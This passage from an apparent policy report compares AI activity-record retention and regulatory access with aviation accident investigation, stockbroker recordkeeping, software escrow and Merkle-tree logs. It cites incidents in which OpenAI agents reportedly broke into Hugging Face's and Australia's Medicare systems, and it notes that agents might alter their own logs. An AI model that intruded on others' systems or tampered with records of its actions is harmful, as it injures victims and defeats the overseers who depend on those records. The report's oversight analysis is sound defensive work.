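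The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require an annual audit of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million. As in Illinois, the auditor could see any record reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer could forbid copying and note-taking.

The very largest developers, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would assess the company continuously, and its work would cover internal use. It would have several advantages over the auditor:

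- Any security rules that the developer imposed on it would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.
- It would have to describe in its report any important limit on what it could see.
- It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not ask for changes first.
- The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident.

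Both the verifier and the developer would have to keep each unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The Under Secretary and the attorney general could see these records on request, but the public could not use freedom-of-information law to get them from either official. The government would therefore have a right to see the evidence without having to store it, and a developer that destroyed its own copy would know that the verifier had another.

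The weakness is the phrase "materials supporting the report". If a verifier relied on 500 transcripts from March, two organisations would have to keep them for five years, but the verification provisions would not stop the developer from deleting every other March transcript a week later. An incident that nobody had noticed by then would probably be in the deleted transcripts.

Unlike the three state laws, the July text also treats "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. It would let members of the public report incidents to the Under Secretary, so a victim like Hugging Face would not have to wait for the developer to do so.

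Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally signed on.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than FRONTIER by requiring government approval before a company could release an advanced model. It would also rely on independent verification organisations. The power to license gives a regulator strong leverage over records, because the regulator can refuse approval until it has seen them. But companies use models internally before releasing them, so that leverage depends largely on whether the licence would also cover internal use before release.

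### Officials or private verifiers

Supporters of private verifiers argue that the government isn't ready to do the work. *Send them in*, an essay by the policy writer Leicht, describes CAISI as talented but caught up in the politics of the Commerce Department, and says nobody knows which part of the government will end up in charge of AI. If one agency builds up expertise and another is put in charge, that expertise may go to waste, whereas a private evaluator could work for whichever agency is chosen. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, adds that reliable safety tests don't exist yet, and that licensing verifiers would draw talent and investment into developing them.

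Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. No private market for this kind of assurance exists yet, so ARI wants the government to do the work first and gradually hand it over if a healthy market develops. OpenAI also calls for a stronger CAISI in its blueprint for federal regulation, as summarised by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

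The small number of frontier developers is a good argument for government inspectors. Placing two resident inspectors at each of six developers would require twelve people. They could not read everything, but inspectors at nuclear plants don't either. The Examiner's point about missing tests matters less for records than for models, because checking whether an agent used somebody else's credentials requires access and patience more than new science.

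Leicht's more fundamental objection is that such permanent access is "too intrusive to be done by government directly". He compares it with the Chinese Communist Party's presence inside companies, and prefers third parties because they put some distance between officials and the people with deep access. His objection deserves weight at AI companies, where the transcripts show what employees are thinking about as well as what the AI systems did. Still, federal inspectors have had offices inside privately owned nuclear plants for nearly fifty years without running them. The NRC's example suggests that tight limits on what inspectors may do with their access matter more than whether the government employs them.

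### What happens to the records after a crash

The NTSB works in the opposite way from a resident inspector. It has no permanent staff at airlines and no power to fine them or ground their aircraft. When a serious accident happens, however, its investigators can enter the site, inspect any related record, and issue subpoenas. The evidence then passes through several hands:

1. The airline must notify the NTSB immediately. It must preserve the wreckage, the recorders, and the records of the flight, the crew and the aircraft's maintenance until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. It may move wreckage to rescue people or protect the public, but should first photograph or sketch it where possible.
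2. NTSB investigators take the recorders to the agency's laboratory in Washington, where specialists download the data.
3. A small group listens to the cockpit audio and writes a transcript. It usually includes experts from the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, who agree to keep what they hear confidential.
4. The NTSB publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports.
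5. When the NTSB no longer needs the recorders and the wreckage, it returns them to their owner.

The airline must also keep its own internal reports and memos about the accident until the NTSB allows it to discard them.

Even an agency with all these powers can't obtain records that were never made or have been erased. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and nobody switched it off after the landing, so it recorded over the incident. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours. Investigators also wanted to know who had removed the panel at Boeing's factory and failed to bolt it back properly. Boeing could not find any record of the work because no one had written one, and security-camera footage from the time had been overwritten.

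AI developers could have both problems, so custody after an accident is only as good as the rules on recording and retention before it.

### The cockpit recording that nobody may release

Federal law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio to the public, though the agency may publish relevant parts of the transcript. People suing over a crash can get a recording only if a judge listens to it in private and decides that the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial, and the judge must then restrict who hears it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, may not use cockpit recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

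These limits are part of why pilots tolerate a microphone that records everything they say at work. Similar limits could apply to the prompts that a developer's employees write. An investigator may need to know that an engineer told an agent to ignore a warning, but the public rarely needs to see the engineer's unrelated remarks. Protecting those remarks would give staff less reason to hold sensitive conversations where they aren't recorded.

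The NTSB's protection of cockpit recordings proved incomplete in 2026, when people used AI to turn images of the sound, which the agency had published, back into approximate audio. Such images show how strong each frequency is from moment to moment and preserve most of the information in a sound. They leave out the exact alignment of the waves, but software can estimate that well enough to make the result recognisable.

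The NTSB itself had released something that was safe when people could only look at it, and better software made it unsafe. A custodian of AI transcripts would have to make similar decisions about summaries, charts and redacted excerpts, and might get some of them wrong for the same reason. For instance, redacted excerpts that reveal nothing one year could let a much better model reconstruct a training method the next. The safest approach is probably to release less of the underlying data than seems necessary and let a second trusted expert check the original in private.

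### An accident investigator for AI

Arnold and Llerena propose an AI equivalent of the NTSB that could issue subpoenas. Their case for short incident reports depends on agencies also having investigative powers. A reporting form can cover only the problems its designers anticipated, whereas investigators could follow the evidence and demand records that the developer didn't think to include.

An agency like this would have done better than METR, which needed an invitation to visit OpenAI and depended on OpenAI's choice of questions and files. The agency could have copied the message board and all the relevant transcripts at the start, investigated how training had contributed, and returned whenever it had a new question. It could also have resisted redactions that protected OpenAI's reputation more than its secrets.

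But aircraft recorders are unusually convenient evidence. Regulations specify what they must record, and all of it fits in one or two strong boxes. A modern flight data recorder typically stores up to 1,024 measurements a second, at 12 bits each, for 25 hours:

1,024 × 12 bits × 90,000 seconds ÷ 8 = about 138 megabytes

The transcripts METR has proposed being able to read each day would total about 2.3 terabytes, enough to fill nearly 17,000 such recorders.

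| | Aircraft recorders | AI activity records |
|---|---|---|
| What they contain | Measurements and audio channels specified by regulation | Whatever each developer's software happens to log |
| Where they are | In one or two boxes on the aircraft | Across many systems, some of them outside the company |
| Who needs them meanwhile | Mostly the investigators | The developer, to fix and run its models |
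| When the duty to preserve them begins | At a crash, which is hard to miss | When somebody realises that there was an incident |
| Whether the subject can alter them | No, except by switching them off or letting them run | Possibly, if an agent can reach the logs |

The most serious difference may be timing. Everyone knows when an aircraft has crashed, but OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before they understood that their agents had attacked another company. They replaced the server that held the agents' message board on 6 July, two weeks before they realized this. If a duty to preserve evidence began only with an accident, it would not have covered the server on that date, because nobody yet thought there had been one. An AI accident law would therefore need a retention rule that applied all the time, and perhaps a lower threshold for preserving evidence than for reporting an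 incident. For example, the law could require a company to save the relevant logs whenever its security team investigated an agent, even if the team decided it was a false alarm.

The lack of standards would be easier to fix. Early flight recorders stored only a few measurements, and regulators added more over decades as investigators discovered what data was missing. An investigator of AI systems could begin with the fields nearly every inquiry would need, such as timestamps, permissions and the exact version of the model, and expand the list after each investigation.

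The agency still could not take all the records, because there would be too many. It would have to copy those from the relevant period and leave the originals with the developer, which could continue to use them. If the period were too narrow, it could exclude the cause, as the dates OpenAI set for METR may have done. An investigator with a subpoena could at least widen the period later, if the developer had kept the other records.

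### The government as permanent custodian

Some of these problems would disappear if developers routinely sent every transcript to a federal archive. The government would not need to know in advance which runs were important, and a company could not delete the evidence of an incident it had failed to notice.

A federal custodian would also have advantages over an outside assessor. It could demand the records and punish a company for withholding them. It would not depend on a developer's invitation, fees or free computing, and it would not compete with the companies whose secrets it held. ARI (2026) and other organisations made a related argument in a letter to the Senate on 16 September, asking for mandatory, independent audits because companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes. The letter did not ask for a federal archive, and there are good reasons not to ask for one.

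The archive would be a top target for foreign intelligence services. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China got into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account. All three of the main AI bills would put their new regulator in the Commerce Department. The government's classified systems are much harder to break into, but storing the archive there would restrict who could read it and slow independent checks. Encrypting the files and giving someone else the key would help more.

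A government agency could hold labs' records without having to make all of them public. The Freedom of Information Act already protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and Congress can exempt other material, as the July version of FRONTIER does for verifiers' reports and supporting materials. But an exemption also hides how well the agency is doing its job. If the agency ignored evidence of a dangerous incident, outsiders might never find out. Regular reports to Congress could reduce that risk, especially if they included the number of reported incidents that the agency had not investigated.

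Staffing is a bigger problem. An agency can store transcripts cheaply, but it would need people who understand them, and those people could earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and an AI agency could pay for expertise the same way. Building a staff of experienced investigators would still take time, and the agency would need a great deal of computing power to search the archive with AI.

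The most worrying objection is that an administration could use the records to pressure companies. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) analyses this as part of a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing model releases "based on unspecified criteria". By early November, officials were still refusing to publish information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

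This shows that officials have been willing to stop models without publishing the standard they apply, though it doesn't show that the government misused a company's activity records or that the Commerce Department was wrong to worry about Anthropic's models. If officials also had every transcript, they could search years of ordinary work for an embarrassing incident whenever they wanted a concession. Nearly any developer's archive would probably contain one. Officials could also keep quiet about an incident at a company they favoured, or one that involved the government's own use of AI.

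Developers that feared this would have a reason to record less, so the archive would be less complete even though it was better protected from deletion. Aviation reduces the same danger by having separate organisations investigate and punish, and by restricting what the FAA can do with cockpit audio. An AI law could do the same and still let prosecutors act if a company lied or destroyed evidence.

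Congress could also limit the government's power over models directly. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes how the July FRONTIER Act would have done this. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the grounds in writing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

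These are good protections, and under the bill a federal agency could have restricted a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by following them. An administration might still restrict a model through export controls by giving a different reason. Leicht proposes something much more informal, in which the White House telephones a company and asks it to admit investigators. He concedes that this would replace one objectionable concentration of power with another, but thinks it's a decent trade because Congress may be too slow. The arrangement could work for a single urgent investigation, but it would be a poor basis for handing over a complete archive, because the White House could call again and ask for something else.

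The case for government custody is therefore strongest for a limited set of records and a limited time. After a serious incident, a federal investigator could take a copy of the relevant files, keep it until the investigation ended, and then return or destroy it. Between incidents, inspectors could read the records at the company and take only what they needed to support a finding. The developer would still hold nearly all of the originals, so inspectors would need another way to tell whether it had changed them.

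### When the victim is in another country

An American investigator would not necessarily help people in other countries harmed by an American company's agents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's records of the agent's work were presumably in the United States, and the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

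Like Hugging Face, Australia could look for traces in its own systems. The traces might show which files the agent had opened, but not what someone had told it to do or whether it had understood that it was breaking in. The delay could have damaged even this evidence. If a portal deletes its logs after 90 days, the entries from a breach in June start to disappear in September.

A US archive would not have solved this on its own. The July version of FRONTIER would let state attorneys general sign up to receive incident reports, but it gives no similar right to foreign governments or to the owners of systems that an agent enters. An agency that had to protect trade secrets would probably refuse to share a transcript unless the law or an international agreement specified when it could.

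Aviation has had such an agreement for decades. Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. If the same rule applied to AI, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare breach, with an American representative helping it get OpenAI's records.

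A treaty like that would take years to negotiate, but a national law could give victims some of the benefit much sooner. It could require developers to notify the owner of any system their agents entered without permission, and to keep the transcripts until the owner has had a fair chance to request them. The 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois set for reports to the state would be a reasonable deadline for the notice.

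## Stockbrokers' records: a third party who can open the archive

American stockbrokers store their own records, but since 1997 any firm that keeps them only in electronic form has had to name somebody who will open the archive for regulators if the firm doesn't. This person had to be an outsider until 2023, when firms were first allowed to name one of their own executives. Under a similar rule, AI developers would still keep their own transcripts, but an inspector would no longer depend entirely on the developer's cooperation to read them.

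### What a broker has to keep

Brokers' duty to keep records comes from Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* gives the version in force in July 2026. A broker must keep its daily record of purchases and sales for at least six years. It must keep its bank statements, contracts, internal auditors' working papers and all business communications, including memos between its own offices, for at least three years. These records must be easily accessible for the first two years. A firm that gives up its registration must still keep them for the rest of the period.

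This covers much more than the state AI laws, which mainly preserve documents that a developer writes for the public or the state. The internal memo is probably the closest thing on the list to a transcript. If brokers can keep their employees' routine messages for three years, developers can presumably do the same with the instructions their employees give to agents.

But a retention rule doesn't help with messages that never reach the archive. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in penalties, largely because staff had discussed business by text on their personal phones and the firms had not preserved the messages. An engineer who ran an agent outside the developer's usual logging software would leave the same kind of gap.

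### Unalterable files or a history of changes

Until 2023, brokers had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" or WORM. The SEC wrote this requirement in 1997 with optical disks in mind, but later accepted ordinary storage with software that blocks changes until the retention period ends.

The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains why the agency added an alternative to WORM storage. Brokers worked on live systems that changed with every trade, then copied snapshots into a separate WORM system kept only to satisfy the rule. Even the SEC's examiners usually asked for records from the live system because it was easier to search. They would turn to the WORM copy if they suspected that someone had altered a record, which is rare but is the main reason to have an unalterable copy.

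Under the alternative, a broker can keep its records on the system it uses every day if that system has an audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also contain enough information to re-create the original record.

In 2017, some trade associations asked the SEC for a looser rule that would require only "appropriate systems and controls", as the regulator of the futures markets did. The SEC refused because an examiner can test an audit trail by checking whether the system can produce a deleted record. The same reasoning would help with AI developers' safety frameworks, since an auditor can test a promise to reproduce any deleted transcript much more easily than a promise of appropriate oversight.

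The SEC's final rule covers only finished records, a concession that would be dangerous for AI. The draft had required brokers to be able to re-create interim versions of a record, but some firms objected that their systems couldn't always do this. Under the final rule, a broker needs an audit trail for its daily list of trades, for example, but not for each update to the list during the day. An AI agent's run can last many hours. If its transcript counted as a record only at the end, the agent or an employee could delete a step before then without leaving a trace in the audit trail. A rule for developers should therefore treat each step as a finished record as soon as it happens.

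Developers would probably want both kinds of storage. WORM suits transcripts, because nobody has a good reason to edit the record of what an agent did. An audit trail is better for permissions, which change all the time. It could show what an agent had permission to do at 3 p.m. on 12 March, even if someone changed the settings an hour later.

In either case the broker runs the system. An administrator with enough access, or an agent that had taken over the administrator's account, might be able to falsify both a record and its history.

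### The outsider's promise

Under the original rule, at least one third party had to have access to a broker's electronic archive and be able to download records from it. The third party signed a promise to do so for regulators, which went to the body that examines the broker, usually the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The promise works as follows:

1. A regulator asks the broker for a record.
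2. The broker fails to produce it in a readable form.
3. The regulator gives the broker reasonable notice that it will go to the third party.
4. The third party downloads the record and hands it over.

The third party usually has nothing to do. The promise matters when, for instance, a broker has collapsed and lacks the staff to answer requests.

A company that stores a broker's records makes a separate promise, traditionally to let the SEC examine the records during business hours and to supply complete copies. Cloud companies said they couldn't promise this because their customers often encrypt the files and keep the keys. Since the 2022 amendments, a cloud company can instead promise to help "within its ability" and not to "impede or prevent" access, if the broker can reach the records without its help. The SEC pointed out that the cloud company can still block the broker's access.

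AI developers could divide the work the same way. An inspector would need both a cloud company's promise not to obstruct the inspection and the designated third party's promise to make the files readable.

### An executive instead of an outsider

In 2021 the SEC proposed to transfer the third party's role to a senior officer of the broker. Firms had complained that the requirement was outdated and that giving an outsider access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats".

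Three companies that commented on the proposal were concerned about losing the third party. NCC Group, a security company, argued that brokers cooperate more readily when they know a regulator has "an alternative and independent means to access records". 17a-4, LLC, which provides the service, said its regular meetings brought a client's compliance and IT teams together to review how the firm stored its records. The benefit is plausible, though the company had a commercial interest in claiming it. RegEd suggested letting firms choose, at least where the third party also stored the records.

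The brokers' trade group, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), worried instead that nobody senior in a large firm could be expected to have every password and know every place where the firm kept records.

The SEC compromised by letting a broker designate either an unaffiliated third party or one of its own executives. The executive can appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists, but remains responsible for keeping the promise. The SEC reasoned that some firms would prefer to keep the job in-house for security, while others would be comfortable with an outsider.

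The weakness of this compromise is that the broker makes the choice, so a firm that expects to quarrel with its regulator can pick the executive. This is a smaller problem for stockbrokers than it would be for AI developers, because a broker needs SEC registration to do business and could lose it by refusing to hand over records. No American law requires a licence to develop a frontier model, so a developer has less to lose. NCC Group's argument for an independent route to the records is therefore stronger for AI developers than for the brokers it was made about.

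### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC has also tried collecting trading data in one place. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators needed almost five months to publish a full explanation of this "flash crash" because they had to piece together data from many exchanges and brokers. Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to follow every order across the whole market.

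According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. Exchanges and brokers report when they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out. A subsidiary of FINRA runs the database and links these reports into a history of each order.

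The links are the most useful feature for checking whether the records are complete. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it, so a missing report should leave a visible gap. METR had to improvise a similar test in the Hugging Face case by matching messages to transcripts. With internal agents, though, the same company would usually write both reports.

The CAT also shows that collecting records on this scale is possible. It received 154 trillion events in 2024:

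154 trillion ÷ 252 trading days = about 611 billion events a day

That is slightly more than the number of tokens METR has proposed being able to read each day, and one event contains much more data than one token. But the system has been expensive. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

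#### The dispute over personal data

The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers into the system. Critics said this made the system a tempting target for hackers and let the government watch people not suspected of anything. The SEC gradually gave way. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for Americans' names, addresses and years of birth. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the customer data they already had.

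Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades, but they must ask a broker who the customer is. This protects privacy while keeping most of the system's value. It wouldn't work nearly as well for AI transcripts, because a name has its own field in a trading record and is easy to remove, whereas a training method may be spread across thousands of lines of an agent's reasoning.

Even with the names removed, a thief who copied the CAT could study how large trading firms behave and perhaps work out their strategies. The SEC's own security has also failed before. In 2016, hackers broke into its system for company filings, and traders profited from results that the companies had not yet published.

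#### Who will run it

The SEC may soon own the CAT as well. Now, 29 exchanges and associations are jointly responsible for it, and the industry pays. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's formula for sharing the cost. The SEC approved a new one in March 2026, which was challenged in the same court eight days later. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all. In February the judge put that case on hold until mid-July.

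In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system and pay for it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the agency or to a body it chose. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the existing arrangement continues in the meantime. SIFMA had asked for this change in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, where it blames the current structure for insular decisions and large cost overruns and asks the SEC to address privacy and data risks.

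The proposal's clock rules would be worth copying for AI, whoever stores the records. Most of the clocks that firms use to time their trades would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and firms would have to check them during the day and save the results for three years. If OpenAI had stored an accurate time for each of its agents' actions, METR would not have had to estimate those times.

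### Software escrow

Businesses often use escrow when they depend on software from a small supplier that might fail. The supplier deposits its source code, the human-readable version of the program, with an escrow agent. All three parties sign a contract that allows the agent to give the code to the customer under certain conditions, usually if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product.

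When a customer claims that one of these things has happened, the agent normally notifies the supplier, which has a fixed period, often about ten working days, to object. If the supplier doesn't object, the agent releases the code. If it does, the agent keeps the deposit until the parties settle or an arbitrator or court decides. This protects the supplier from a false claim, but it means a release can take months.

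A common problem is that the deposit turns out to be useless. It may be several versions out of date, or it may lack a password, an outside component or the instructions for turning the code into a working program. Often nobody finds out until the release, when the people who could have supplied the missing piece may already have left.

Escrow companies therefore sell verification. The cheapest kind confirms that the expected files are there and that they open. A more thorough check compiles the code, and in the best one an independent team builds the program from the deposit alone and runs it. Many customers buy only the cheapest check or none.

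Brokers could once also place in escrow the file formats and source code needed to read their archives, instead of promising to give regulators that information on request. The SEC removed this option in 2022, and no commenter on the proposal objected.

For activity records, it would make more sense to deposit the decryption key than the transcripts. The agent could then do little harm on its own, especially if several holders each had only part of the key. The agent would still need to verify that the records could be opened and were complete. Every month, it could pick 50 transcripts at random, use the key to open them on the developer's premises, and check that the tool outputs and linked sessions were there too. If the developer had changed its encryption and forgotten to deposit the new key, the next monthly check would reveal it.

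### A developer refuses to hand over March

Suppose on 1 June 2027 a federal regulator with a legal right to inspect activity records asks a developer for all its internal transcripts from March. The developer refuses, saying the request is too broad and would reveal how it trains its models. The transcripts are still in the developer's archive.

| Arrangement | Who can open the transcripts? | What happens after the refusal? | What new leak is possible? |
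|---|---|---|---|
| Access right only | The developer | The regulator goes to court and waits | None |
| Designated executive | The developer, including the executive | The executive must defy the company or break a promise to the regulator | None |
| Designated third party | The developer and the third party | The third party downloads March, unless a court stops it | The whole archive, if someone steals the third party's login |
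| Key in escrow | The developer, and the agent once the release conditions are met | The agent releases the key, or waits for an arbitrator if the contract allows objections | Little from the key alone, but everything if the thief also has the files |
| Central database, like the CAT | The regulator and the database's operator | The refusal comes too late, because the regulator has had the transcripts since March | Every developer's transcripts |

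The designated third party gets the regulator its answer fastest without creating a national archive, but the brokers' rule would need some changes. It applies when a firm "fails" to download a record, which fits a lost password or a bankruptcy better than a deliberate refusal on legal grounds. A law for AI developers should say that a refusal counts. Because a request may well cover more than the regulator needs, the law should also give the developer a short, fixed time, perhaps ten days, to ask a judge to narrow it. After that, the third party must act.

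The executive is in a much worse position, because a chief security officer who signed the promise would have to hand over the files against the orders of the person who decides their pay. Some would do it, and the threat of personal liability would help. But the arrangement works better when a company has misplaced its records than when it is withholding them.

A developer could also shut out the third party by cancelling its login on 31 May. That would at least be clear evidence of obstruction, which is harder to explain to a judge than a disagreement about the scope of a request. Regular test downloads would make the cancellation hard to hide.

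The main drawback is the third party's standing access. Anyone with its login could read passwords, descriptions of unfixed security flaws, failed experiments and employees' prompts at any time. If one company did this job for several developers, a single break-in could expose all their records. METR's mishaps in 2026 show that even careful outsiders can lose control of credentials.

Developers could reduce this risk considerably by making the login work only after the regulator had filed a notice, and only for the dates in the notice. Every use would alert the developer. The third party could also send an encrypted copy of the transcripts directly to the regulator, so that its own staff never saw the contents. A developer would have good reason to reject a third party that sold AI services or worked for a rival.

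None of these arrangements would prove that the March files were complete, because the third party can download only what the developer put in the archive.

### The internal auditor and the designated executive

A developer could also ask its own staff to check that the archive is complete and works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, which lets them criticise managers with less fear of the consequences. Listed companies and banks have had them for decades. The European Code of Practice already asks developers to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its most serious risks properly, and internal auditors could do that job.

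Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the models, of the systems around them, and of how the company makes decisions. Activity records fall mostly under system audits, in which auditors would check, for example, whether the logs capture the interactions they should. These audits go out of date more slowly than tests of a model. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual test would miss most of them, while a company's logging system may change much less in a year.

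The designated executive has one task, promised to the regulator, which is to download records when the company fails to produce them. The auditors promise the regulator nothing, but they can look for problems before anyone asks for a record. They could discover in February that a new agent tool wasn't sending its transcripts to the archive, early enough to fix it before March. An executive who had only promised to download files might never notice.

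In the June dispute, the auditors could tell the board that the company had no legal basis for refusing. If the board backed the managers anyway, this proposal would not authorize the auditors to give the transcripts to the regulator. Boards may be especially reluctant to overrule managers at AI companies where the founders still dominate. Gomez and colleagues mention this difficulty, citing earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who was among the first to propose internal audit for these companies.

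They favour a mixed team, with a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists and gives them only the access each job requires. Restricting access would limit what an outsider could leak, and the specialists would depend less on the company for their careers. They also suggest protections such as secure rooms and access that expires.

Ideally, a developer would have both internal auditors and a designated third party. The auditors could run the monthly test by choosing transcripts at random and asking the third party to retrieve them. The results should go to the regulator as well as the board. Otherwise the regulator might not learn that the archive was unreadable until it requested transcripts itself.

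## Certificate Transparency: proving a log is unaltered without handing it over

Someone with access to a developer's archive still can't tell whether the developer edited the files first. Website security had a similar problem, and engineers largely solved it with public logs that even their operators can't rewrite without getting caught. The same mathematics would let an AI developer keep its transcripts private and prove years later that it had not changed them.

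### The fraudulent certificates of 2011

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to that web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and any authority that browsers trust can issue one for almost any site. In June 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Attackers used some of them to intercept Gmail users' connections in Iran, and DigiNotar went bankrupt that September. Google had no way to look up all the certificates issued in its name, because nobody kept a complete public list.

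Google engineers proposed such a list in 2012, and the first log opened in March 2013. The system, Certificate Transparency, works like this:

1. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The website presents the timestamps along with its certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them.
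4. Website owners, or services they hire, watch the logs for certificates they didn't ask for.

Chrome has required this for all new certificates since April 2018, and Safari and Firefox have similar rules. A certificate normally needs timestamps from at least two logs. Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt have all run logs, so browsers don't depend on a single operator.

As Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, point out, the logs don't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate. They let the people it affects find out. In 2015, for example, Google spotted in the logs a certificate for its own domain that it had never requested, from a subsidiary of the security company Symantec. Symantec turned out to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. (The industry never took up version 2.0 of the standard, but the version in use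 builds its logs from the same kind of tree.)

### Eight records in a tree

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An outsider could therefore check a whole archive against a single hash of its contents, but would need every file to recompute that hash. With a hash tree, or Merkle tree, the outsider doesn't need every file.

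With eight records, the log first hashes each record. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left:

```
                      root
               /                \
           h1-4                  h5-8
          /    \                /    \
       h1-2    h3-4          h5-6    h7-8
       /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
      h1  h2  h3  h4        h5  h6  h7  h8
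```

Here h3 is the hash of record 3, and h3-4 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together. If somebody changes one comma in record 3, h3 changes, and so do h3-4, h1-4 and the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the tree. Suppose an outsider already has the root and wants to check record 3. The operator supplies the record and three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The outsider then does the following:

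1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h3-4.
3. Hash h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4.
4. Hash h1-4 with h5-8, and compare the result with the root.

If they match, record 3 has not changed since the operator computed the root, and the outsider has confirmed this without seeing any of the other seven records.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added records since an earlier root. Suppose the log had six records on Monday and has eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was the hash of h1-4 and h5-6. The operator supplies h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The outsider hashes h1-4 with h5-6, which should give Monday's root. They then hash h5-6 with h7-8 to get h5-8, and hash h1-4 with h5-8, which should give Tuesday's root. An operator who had changed record 2 on Monday night would need a single value of h1-4 that produces both roots, and nobody knows how to find one.

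These proofs stay short because each additional hash doubles the number of records a tree can hold. For 10 million transcripts:

2^23 = 8.4 million, which is too few; 2^24 = 16.8 million, which is enough

24 hashes × 32 bytes = 768 bytes

An inclusion proof for one transcript among 10 million takes up about as much space as a paragraph of text. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

The mathematics does not stop a dishonest operator from keeping two trees and showing one to some people and the other to everyone else, since each tree would pass every test. Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party because their standard contains no defence against this. The obvious defence is for outsiders to compare the roots they have received.

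### What an hourly fingerprint would show

Suppose an AI developer builds a tree like this from its activity records. It keeps every transcript on its own machines. Once an hour, it adds the new records and sends the root to three outsiders, perhaps a federal agency, an assessor and a foreign safety institute, who compare what they get. This root is the fingerprint of the whole archive at that moment. A year's worth takes up very little space:

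32 bytes × 8,760 hours = about 280 kilobytes

Certificate logs are public, so anyone can search them for the names of some companies' internal systems. A developer's transcripts would never enter a public log, and their fingerprints could be printed in a newspaper without revealing a training method. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) recommends the same division for records of how a model was trained, with private logs and one public hash.

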